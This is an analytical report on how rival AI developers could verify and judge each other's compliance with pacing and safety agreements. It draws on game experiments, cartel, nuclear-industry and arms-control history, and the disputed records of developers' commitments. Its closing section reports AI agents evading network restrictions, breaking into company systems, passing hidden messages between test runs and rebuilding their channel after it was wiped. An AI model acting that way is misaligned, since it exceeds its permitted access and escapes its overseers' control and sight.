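Players gave an excuse more weight if the partner had a good record. With the higher return, 52 per cent cooperated after an excuse if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but only 16 per cent did if the partner had defected with the same excuse in that round. When the partner admitted a defection after a cooperative round, players cooperated 29 per cent of the time, so the excuse itself made a considerable difference, at least the first time.

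Better evidence of intentions would probably help more. A poster by Arechar and colleagues cites an earlier experiment (Rand and others, 2015) in which cooperation rose when players could see each other's intentions. Requiring people to give something up to send a message may also help. Arechar and colleagues also report that in a price-competition game by Andersson and Wengström (2007), free messages could harm cooperation but messages that cost money improved it. Players in that game saw each other's moves without error, so the experiment did not test excuses.

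The Nottingham messages are equivalent to the weakest explanation a company could give. A company can supply dates, logs and access for an assessor, and a proven lie can damage its reputation with everyone, whereas these players soon moved on to a partner who knew nothing about them. But a company also has far more to gain from a lie than the few pounds at stake here, and has professionals to help word it. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more. Each player was also a single person who knew what they had intended, so the experiment has no equivalent of executives who sincerely deny a breach that a research group has hidden from them.

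### An AI race with a prize

In the experiments described so far, no player gets ahead of another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and told each pair that they represented two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

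The round payoffs, in units worth two pence, also favoured Unsafe.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

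The next table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks this looks like an assurance game, but a player can also cheat a little. Choosing Unsafe in one of nine rounds, against a rival who never does, puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. That single choice is worth about 99 units even at the highest risk, so the incentive to take a small lead is strong in every treatment.

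Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. (The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later.)

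In the simpler analyses, players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The estimate is smaller and only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. Players may have been copying their rivals, as in tit-for-tat, but some of the pattern may come from differences between pairs.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

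The experiment is most useful as a baseline for a world without an agreement. The players saw each other's moves immediately and without error, but could not talk or make promises. Most of their choices were Unsafe, even when this put their own winnings at serious risk. In the analytic models, firms prefer to slow down together when the danger is high enough, but in the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. However, the danger threatened only the winner, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a disaster that would also ruin their rivals. The prize was also only £2, and someone who gambles with that amount in a 20-minute online task might be much more careful with a company, as might a board that has to approve the decision.

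### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026), repeated the race with AI language models as players and compared the results with the data on people. It used seven models, most of them small and cheap versions, with 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to people, at 54 per cent.

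Models and people also reacted differently to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people (after the first round), four of the models, and a simulated population in which successful strategies spread. Fernández Domingos and Han used this simulation, shown here at its standard settings, to interpret their experiment.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
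| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the abrupt change in the simulation, almost always choosing Unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk. People's choices changed far less than the simulation predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce them only by assuming weak selection and a lot of random variation, which means that the players responded only loosely to payoffs.

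People also differed from each other much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play. All 11 occurred among people, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them and every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the variation among people. That variation matters because an agreement has to survive its least cooperative member.

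The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two Gemini models it was the level of risk. When the researchers' instructions gave a model the most risk-seeking of six characters instead of the most cautious, its share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with their choices.

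It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the comparison, so some of the differences between those models may come from errors in tracking the race. Researchers could afford to have language models play thousands of races under any proposed agreement, but the results would depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions, and would be poor evidence of how a company's executives would behave.

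## Case studies: cartels, industry safety bodies and arms control

Companies and governments have kept agreements for years with far more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments had, and some left records of how they handled suspected breaches. The most detailed records come from cartels. Cartels harm their customers and are generally illegal, but their members are tempted to cheat much as AI developers in a pacing agreement would be.

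### The Sugar Institute

In December 1927, fourteen companies with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute, to stop secret price cuts. It operated until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal. Louis Placé, vice-president of a mid-sized refiner in Philadelphia, wrote over 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930, for about six colleagues. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used these notes in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* to reconstruct how the refiners judged each other.

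The Institute never fixed prices or market shares. Refiners already announced their prices publicly and often matched each other's changes within minutes, so a refiner could take customers from the others only by offering a hidden discount. Almost any contract term could hide such a discount, so the Institute standardised the terms.

| Term | How it could hide a discount | The Institute's rule |
|---|---|---|
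| Damaged sugar | A refiner could invoice good sugar as damaged | Report every sale, with the amount, reason and price |
| Credit | A favoured buyer could have longer to earn the discount for cash payment | The same seven days for everyone |
| Storage | A broker who also ran a warehouse could undercharge for storage | No broker may also store sugar |
| Delivery | A buyer could take sugar late, at the old price, after prices rose | Delivery within 30 days |

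These rules made some business less efficient. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge and were willing to pay the higher railway rate, the Institute refused, because barge deliveries made discounts too easy to hide. The Institute also had to keep revising the rules. After it banned storage in customers' warehouses, refiners moved their sugar to warehouses affiliated with brokers, so it banned that too. It issued written interpretations of its code, which members cited as precedents.

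Members heard accusations at their weekly meetings. In March 1929 American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of secretly cutting prices by loading barges without charge. American said that "free on board" only required a refiner to place the sugar within reach of the vessel's tackle, while Federal took the words literally. In another case, an investigator found an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and decided it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, so the Institute told all the members about the error. Placé still believed privately that the broker would end up selling the sugar, but the refiners cleared Godchaux because the evidence did not prove this.

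They also accepted that a shortage of barges could delay deliveries, that clerks made mistakes on invoices, and that investigators could be wrong. One investigator reported a discount on a large amount of powdered sugar when the refiner had only cut the price of one barrel of caked sugar. But the most common excuse was to blame the broker. This was plausible, because brokers earned a commission on every sale and had more to gain from cheating than the refiners did, but it was also convenient, because the refiner profited from the sale too.

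A refiner had good reason to wait for a hearing before retaliating, because the others might mistake retaliation by a single refiner for a breach. The Institute also expected members to announce departures in advance. One refiner praised Savannah for explaining at a board meeting why it had to change its practices to meet competition. The others understood the change and did not retaliate, whereas unexplained announcements by other refiners had started expensive feuds.

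When the Institute uncovered a single act of cheating, the refiner usually confessed or offered an excuse, then stopped, and nothing more happened. If the cheating continued, or a refiner broke a rule openly, the others typically copied the breach, for example by delivering late themselves or charging the same lower freight rate. The only case in which a member threatened to have the whole code suspended was in the South, where refiners were breaking many rules at once.

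In Green and Porter's model, the cartel punishes innocent members so that nobody ever cheats. The refiners instead tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. Genesove and Mullin attribute this partly to the brokers, whose cheating made it hard to tell what a refiner had intended. It would also have been hard to instruct brokers to follow the rules one month, ignore them the next and then return to them. Mild responses to small breaches did not ruin the agreement, because the refiners still retaliated massively against wholesale cheating.

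The agreement raised profits. The refiners' average margin over variable costs rose from about 3 per cent of the list price in the three years before the Institute to 8 per cent in the three years after. If the Institute also reduced secret discounts, the true increase was larger. However, Placé's notes cover only eighteen months from one company's point of view, and they cannot show how much cheating went undetected.

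*The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) describes how the refiners found it harder to agree on what to disclose. Members reported their production and deliveries each week, and the Institute gave them only the totals. American refused to report its sales, and other large refiners followed. The Institute then sent sales totals only to companies that reported their own, but each company that dropped out made the totals less useful and more revealing about those that remained. By May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting, and the Institute gave up. Audits also met resistance. Godchaux called one of the Institute's investigators biased, and later withdrew its consent to an audit because its rival Colonial had not undergone one.

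Like the sugar refiners, AI developers are few enough to hear accusations at regular meetings and to agree in advance on what counts as a new model or a training run. Their research groups resemble the brokers, since a group may want to break a limit that its company means to keep. But sugar refining hardly changed in these years, and a refiner could recover from losing a few customers, whereas a developer might never recover from a rival's secret six-month lead. Copying the breach is also a much worse remedy for AI developers, because it would restart the race they had agreed to stop.

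### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested whether price wars in other cartels were a response to cheating or to bad luck by studying the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to examine whether the railways switched between cooperation and competition, or whether prices merely followed changes in demand and costs. He concluded that the railways did switch. Green and Porter's model predicts this, but it would also happen in a cartel whose members cheated and were caught.

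The events before the price wars are therefore more informative. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's theory with one in which a cartel has to lower its prices during booms, when cheating is most tempting. He found "some support" for Green and Porter. He also considered whether railways had secretly cut their rates, which no member does in Green and Porter's model. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, accounted for competing transport rates and commodity market shocks, which Porter had left out. They found that unexpected commodity shocks, not demand cycles, set off the cartel's unstable periods.

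On balance, this evidence favours noise over cheating as the cause of the price wars, though not decisively. A railway could have responded to an unexpected shock by secretly cutting its rates, and price and quantity data alone would not show whether the shock or the secret cut started the price war that followed.

AI developers would be in a similar position if they judged each other only by the models they release. A rival's sudden improvement could come from a forbidden training run or from a good idea. Developers would have even less information than the railways did, because they have no equivalent of a weekly freight rate.

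### Cartels that reported their own sales

Some later cartels had no public price to watch. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the five main producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, divided the world market in the early 1990s. Each month they told an executive at Ajinomoto, one of the five, how much they had sold. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than their quotas. Producers of citric acid used a similar system and had independent Swiss auditors check the figures. In 1991, one of these producers had to buy 7,000 tons from another.

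The compensation gave cartel members a reason to under-report their sales. Some did, including Ajinomoto, which hid 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors. Yet the lysine agreement was largely successful, and in the carbonless paper cartel, a later comparison with actual sales showed that members' reports had been accurate.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain this with a model in which total demand is fairly steady and does not depend on the cartel's price. If one company hides some of its sales, the reported total looks too low. The companies cannot tell who lied, or whether demand was simply weak, but a lower total makes the cartel more likely to collapse. A company reports honestly if

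(increase in the chance of collapse per hidden ton) × (value to the company of keeping the cartel) ≥ (compensation saved per hidden ton)

Suppose compensation is $100 a ton and the cartel's future is worth $10 million to each member. A company that hides 1,000 tons saves $100,000. If this raises the chance of collapse by one percentage point, the company also loses $100,000 on average, so any larger increase makes honesty the better choice. But weak demand has the same effect. At that rate, if sales fall 5,000 tons below their maximum, the cartel has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing even if every member reports honestly.

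The method therefore fails if demand varies too much. In a simple version of the model with five companies, where every level of demand between the lowest and the highest is equally likely, the method works only if the highest level is less than five-thirds of the lowest. Auditors can help, but although a company can prove with an invoice that it made a sale, no document can prove that it made no others.

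A developer has the same difficulty proving that it carried out no training runs beyond those it reported. Developers could copy the cartels' method by reporting how much computing they used and comparing the total with the number of chips manufacturers had delivered to them. A developer that had used too much could give up computing time to the others. But the lysine producers sold a standard product to a predictable market, whereas the supply of AI chips is growing fast and many chips are used for work other than training new models. A hidden run might therefore not leave a noticeable gap in the total.

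### Two industry safety bodies

Unlike a cartel member that cheats, a company that falls short of a safety standard usually saves money or effort rather than taking customers from its rivals. But if the shortcut leads to an accident, the whole industry may suffer. After disasters in their industries, American nuclear utilities and chemical companies set up very different organisations to deal with this problem.

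The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the utilities. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

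| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Visiting inspectors, some of them from other utilities | Each company checks itself, and its chief executive signs the result |
| What they check | How well the plant is run | Progress on over 100 management practices, with no required results |
| Who learns the result | The plant's managers and, in closed meetings, the heads of other utilities | The trade association |
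| What follows a bad result | Pressure from other utilities, higher insurance premiums and, rarely, a report to the regulator | An offer of help |

INPO's inspectors could see for themselves whether a plant had a problem and whether its managers were trying to fix it, so they depended less on the managers' explanation. INPO could also turn to the government when its own pressure failed. King and Lenox note that it twice showed its assessment of a plant to the nuclear regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

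Responsible Care had no way to distinguish a company that was struggling from one that was not trying. Its roughly 180 member companies set their own targets and pace. A company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the programme, but had never used it.

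King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that membership had not led to faster environmental improvement and that, if anything, members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies with poor records had a particular reason to join, because membership made them look like everyone else.

The industry replied in 2002 that it had since modernised the programme and added mandatory security measures with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later reported that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. The rise in share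 prices is also a warning, because a safety programme can reassure the public whether or not it makes anyone safer.

The contrast between the two bodies is consistent with the argument for sanctions but cannot prove it, because they differed in many other ways. There were far fewer nuclear utilities than chemical companies, and they had the backing of a strong regulator. They also rarely competed for the same customers, so one utility could let another's engineers inspect its plant without revealing much of commercial value.

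As in the chemical and nuclear industries, one company's accident could hurt all AI developers. By agreeing to outside audits in the White House Accord, AI developers have promised more than chemical companies did in the early years of Responsible Care, but they likewise do not see each other's results. They also lack INPO's shared inspectors and its link between safety ratings and insurance. INPO's use of peer reviewers would be hard to copy, because an engineer from a rival laboratory could learn valuable secrets in an afternoon.

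### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles and missile defences. They created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met privately to discuss compliance. Each government relied on its own satellites for evidence, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the treaties covered.

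In its early years the Commission settled several disputes without a public accusation. The Soviet Union complained that American shelters over missile silos blocked the view from above. The United States said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, and later made them smaller. The United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet Union said the silos were for launch control, and the United States accepted this after further observation. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling old launchers. It agreed not to begin sea trials of more submarines with replacement missiles until it had finished the dismantling, so it could not gain from the delay.

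The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct missile defences, which the treaty strictly limited. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

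The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States did not believe this, because the radar looked like known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites. The Soviet Union also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. The Commission could not resolve the dispute. In 1987 the Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the site and then stopped construction, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not publicly admit that the radar violated the treaty until October 1989. The Soviet Union later dismantled it.

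The Soviet Union deliberately departed from the treaty and gave a false explanation, but its purpose was less sinister than some Americans had feared. The radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system, and a permitted site in the far north would have been much more expensive. Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed years to find out the truth. If so, some of the officials who defended the radar may have believed what they said, like executives misled by their own research group.

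The United States kept pressing the issue for six years without leaving the treaty. It could wait because the radar was unfinished and satellites could monitor its construction. AI developers could set up a similar private commission to deal with ambiguous wording and missed deadlines. But satellites can't show them what a rival's data centre is computing, and a forbidden training run could finish in months.

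### Are most breaches innocent?

The Commission's early successes and its failure over Krasnoyarsk fit the two sides of a long debate about international agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because treaties take a lot of effort to negotiate and governments seldom accept one that is against their interests. They attributed breaches mostly to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Chayes and Chayes thought punishment was usually the wrong tool, and recommended clearer rules, more openness, help for governments that struggle to comply, and a forum for settling disputes. They also argued that an agreement needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

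*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that most governments comply with most treaties, but argues that this is because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. The paper calls an agreement "deep" if it requires a large change in behaviour. Deeper agreements bring greater benefits but also increase the gains from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. A good compliance record under shallow agreements therefore does not show that a deep one could work without punishment for violations.

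The two-laboratory example shows how such a record can mislead. With its error rates and discount factor, a laboratory that cheats loses an extra 0.45 on average from a penalty of 1 unit. This is enough to deter a laboratory from breaking a pledge when it would gain 0.1 by doing so, and an observer might see years of perfect compliance and conclude that the laboratories can be trusted. But the same penalty would do almost nothing to stop them from breaking a pacing agreement if they would gain 2.

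Few compliance records could count against the argument of Downs and colleagues, because a shallow treaty would explain good compliance and weak enforcement would explain bad compliance. Testing the argument requires an estimate of what the parties would have done without the agreement. King and Lenox did roughly this when they compared chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, and their result supports the argument.

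The sugar refiners fit Chayes and Chayes's argument better. The refiners' agreement more than doubled margins, so it was not shallow, yet they settled most breaches through discussion and clearer rules. But they could discuss breaches calmly partly because they all knew that widespread cheating would end the agreement.

The depth of an AI developer's promise matters more than its subject. Publishing a safety report is a shallow commitment for a company that already runs the tests, and a late report quite likely has an innocent cause. A pacing agreement would be among the deepest commitments that companies have ever attempted. Even if developers had kept all their existing promises, rivals would have little reason to assume that a breach of a pacing agreement was innocent.

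## The record: how AI developers have kept and explained their commitments

AI developers have kept some of their promises and broken others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Researchers have scored the companies' documents, and a few disputed cases show how companies explain conduct that does not seem to match their promises.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that joined the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each quoted from the text. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the item describes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement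 came from ambiguous wording, so rivals judging each other by the same text would probably disagree at least as often.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92 per cent. Half of them make no models that generate images or sound and got full marks by default, but the other half averaged 84 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the company scores it reports.) All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments.

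A zero can mean that a company did nothing or only that it published nothing. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies did not commit to showing the public how they kept their commitments, and detailed accounts of security measures can help thieves. A company's silence about how it protects model weights is therefore weak evidence that it broke its commitment.

A point can also be weaker evidence of compliance than it appears, because the researchers relied on the companies' own descriptions and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

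The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first seven were already doing. If so, the higher scores partly reflect the problem Downs and colleagues described, in which parties comply well because the agreement requires little of them.

### Scores for the Seoul pledge and safety policies

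The Seoul pledge contains one promise that anyone can check, which is to publish a safety policy. Four companies later joined the original 16 signatories, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 had still not published a policy, including all three Chinese signatories.

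Existing policies are often too vague to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. These scores cover only the text of the policies, and a company with a weak policy may still behave well. But most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can comply without pausing.

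In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The grades also cover matters such as military use and performance on safety benchmarks, so they are a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises. The Index is more useful for its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing their competitors.

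### Promises that change quietly

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers revise their commitments unilaterally. This means they can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' policies, commitment by commitment. For each important change, he asked whether a reader of the developer's own changelog or announcement would learn of it. Eight of the twelve revisions he examined came with a changelog or announcement, and these eight contained 392 important changes.

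| What the developer's account told readers | Share of important changes |
|---|---|
| Which commitments changed, and in which direction | 36% |
| Only the commitment or general area, without the direction or substance | 34% |
| Nothing | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, which published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which used to refer to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version compares the acceleration with "historical rates" and gives no figure, although the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

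Developers failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Even so, failure to clearly identify a particular change is only weak evidence that it was a weakening. In revisions that came with an account of the changes, 78 per cent of all changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 82 per cent of those that the account did not clearly identify.

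Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe a revision by its main themes. He was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models helped him code the changes and carried out the checks, and their coding differed from his mainly on which announcements were clear and which were vague. The broad result holds despite these differences. It suggests that no party to a pacing agreement should be able to revise the text alone, and that each new version should list every change. Otherwise, an assessor who checks a company against its current policy will miss any promise the company has already removed.

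### Four disputed cases

| Case | Promise | Conduct | Company's explanation | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Publish a report on each significant new model | Google published the report about three weeks after opening the model to the public | The first version was experimental | The dates, but not whether the label was sincere |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | The same | OpenAI published no such report | It was not a frontier model | Most of it, by comparing the model with earlier ones |
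| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Add safeguards against misalignment at a certain level of risk | OpenAI released the model, allegedly without them | The wording was ambiguous and did not require them here | The wording, but hardly the facts |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge | Pausing alone would leave the pace to less careful rivals | The new text, but not the motive |

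Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and said a report would follow when the model was generally available. The 2023 commitments do not say whether an experimental version counts as a release, so Google may have believed in good faith that no report was due yet. But if experimental versions do not count, a company can postpone a report indefinitely by calling a widely used model experimental.

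OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is stronger because anyone can run the model. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than some of OpenAI's earlier models, but the company's reasoning models did better in difficult mathematics and science. The commitments cover only models that are "overall more powerful" than earlier ones, so they probably did not apply to GPT-4.1.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is harder to settle. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of omitting the safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, that its own policy requires at this level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI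 disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction.

The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The column describing the risk mentions long-range autonomy. The column listing the safeguards does not set that condition, but it requires the misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention public release. A second table requires a report on these safeguards for any model with a High rating, but in the row on long-range autonomy, so it could support either side. OpenAI's reading is possible, though the first table better supports its critics' reading.

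Outsiders could do little to test OpenAI's other claim, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI published its interpretation of the policy in the safety report released with the model. This was better than publishing it after the accusation, but it would have been more convincing to publish it before the company had a model that needed it.

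In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company still uses its *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A rival that suspects a breach must now work out which document applies.

Anthropic's case differs from the other three because the company changed its promise openly. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Zhu counted 86 important changes in this revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and four strengthened one. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not mention 27 of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list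 of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It published a marked-up comparison for five of the policy's seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

The argument that pausing alone is pointless may well be sincere, and it follows from the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. But a company that only wanted to avoid falling behind its competitors would make the same argument. The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate, with no exception for a company with close rivals.

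### Clauses that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions for using the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

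OpenAI therefore has to give public notice, but its conditions do not require it to show its evidence or hear the rival's side. Legal duties to report changes do not fill this gap. Zhu describes a Californian rule requiring large developers to publish and justify any material modification of their policy within 30 days. But relying on a clause already in the policy does not modify it, so under this rule alone, Anthropic could decide, without telling anyone, that its lead was too small to justify a pause.

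A company with such a clause behaves somewhat like a tit-for-tat player, and its mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose company A wrongly concludes that company B has no comparable safeguards, perhaps because B keeps them secret, and relaxes its own. B sees this and can now invoke its own clause. OpenAI's fourth condition limits the damage by requiring a company to stay more protective than the other developer. If A and B both adopted it and judged each other correctly, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But the scores for model weights show how little companies reveal about their safeguards, so correct judgments are unlikely.

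Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Pacing would need some escape clause of this kind, since no company will slow down indefinitely while its rivals race. The theory of escape clauses suggests that a company using one should give advance notice, show its evidence to an assessor and accept some penalty. OpenAI's clause includes only a form of advance notice.

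### When the company does not know

All four disputed cases concern decisions that the company knew it was making. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also discovered conduct by their own models that they had not known about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got around network restrictions between May and July. The agents exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped the agents' message board and restarted its tests, the agents built a new one within days, so even a sincere assurance from OpenAI that the problem was over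 would soon have been false.

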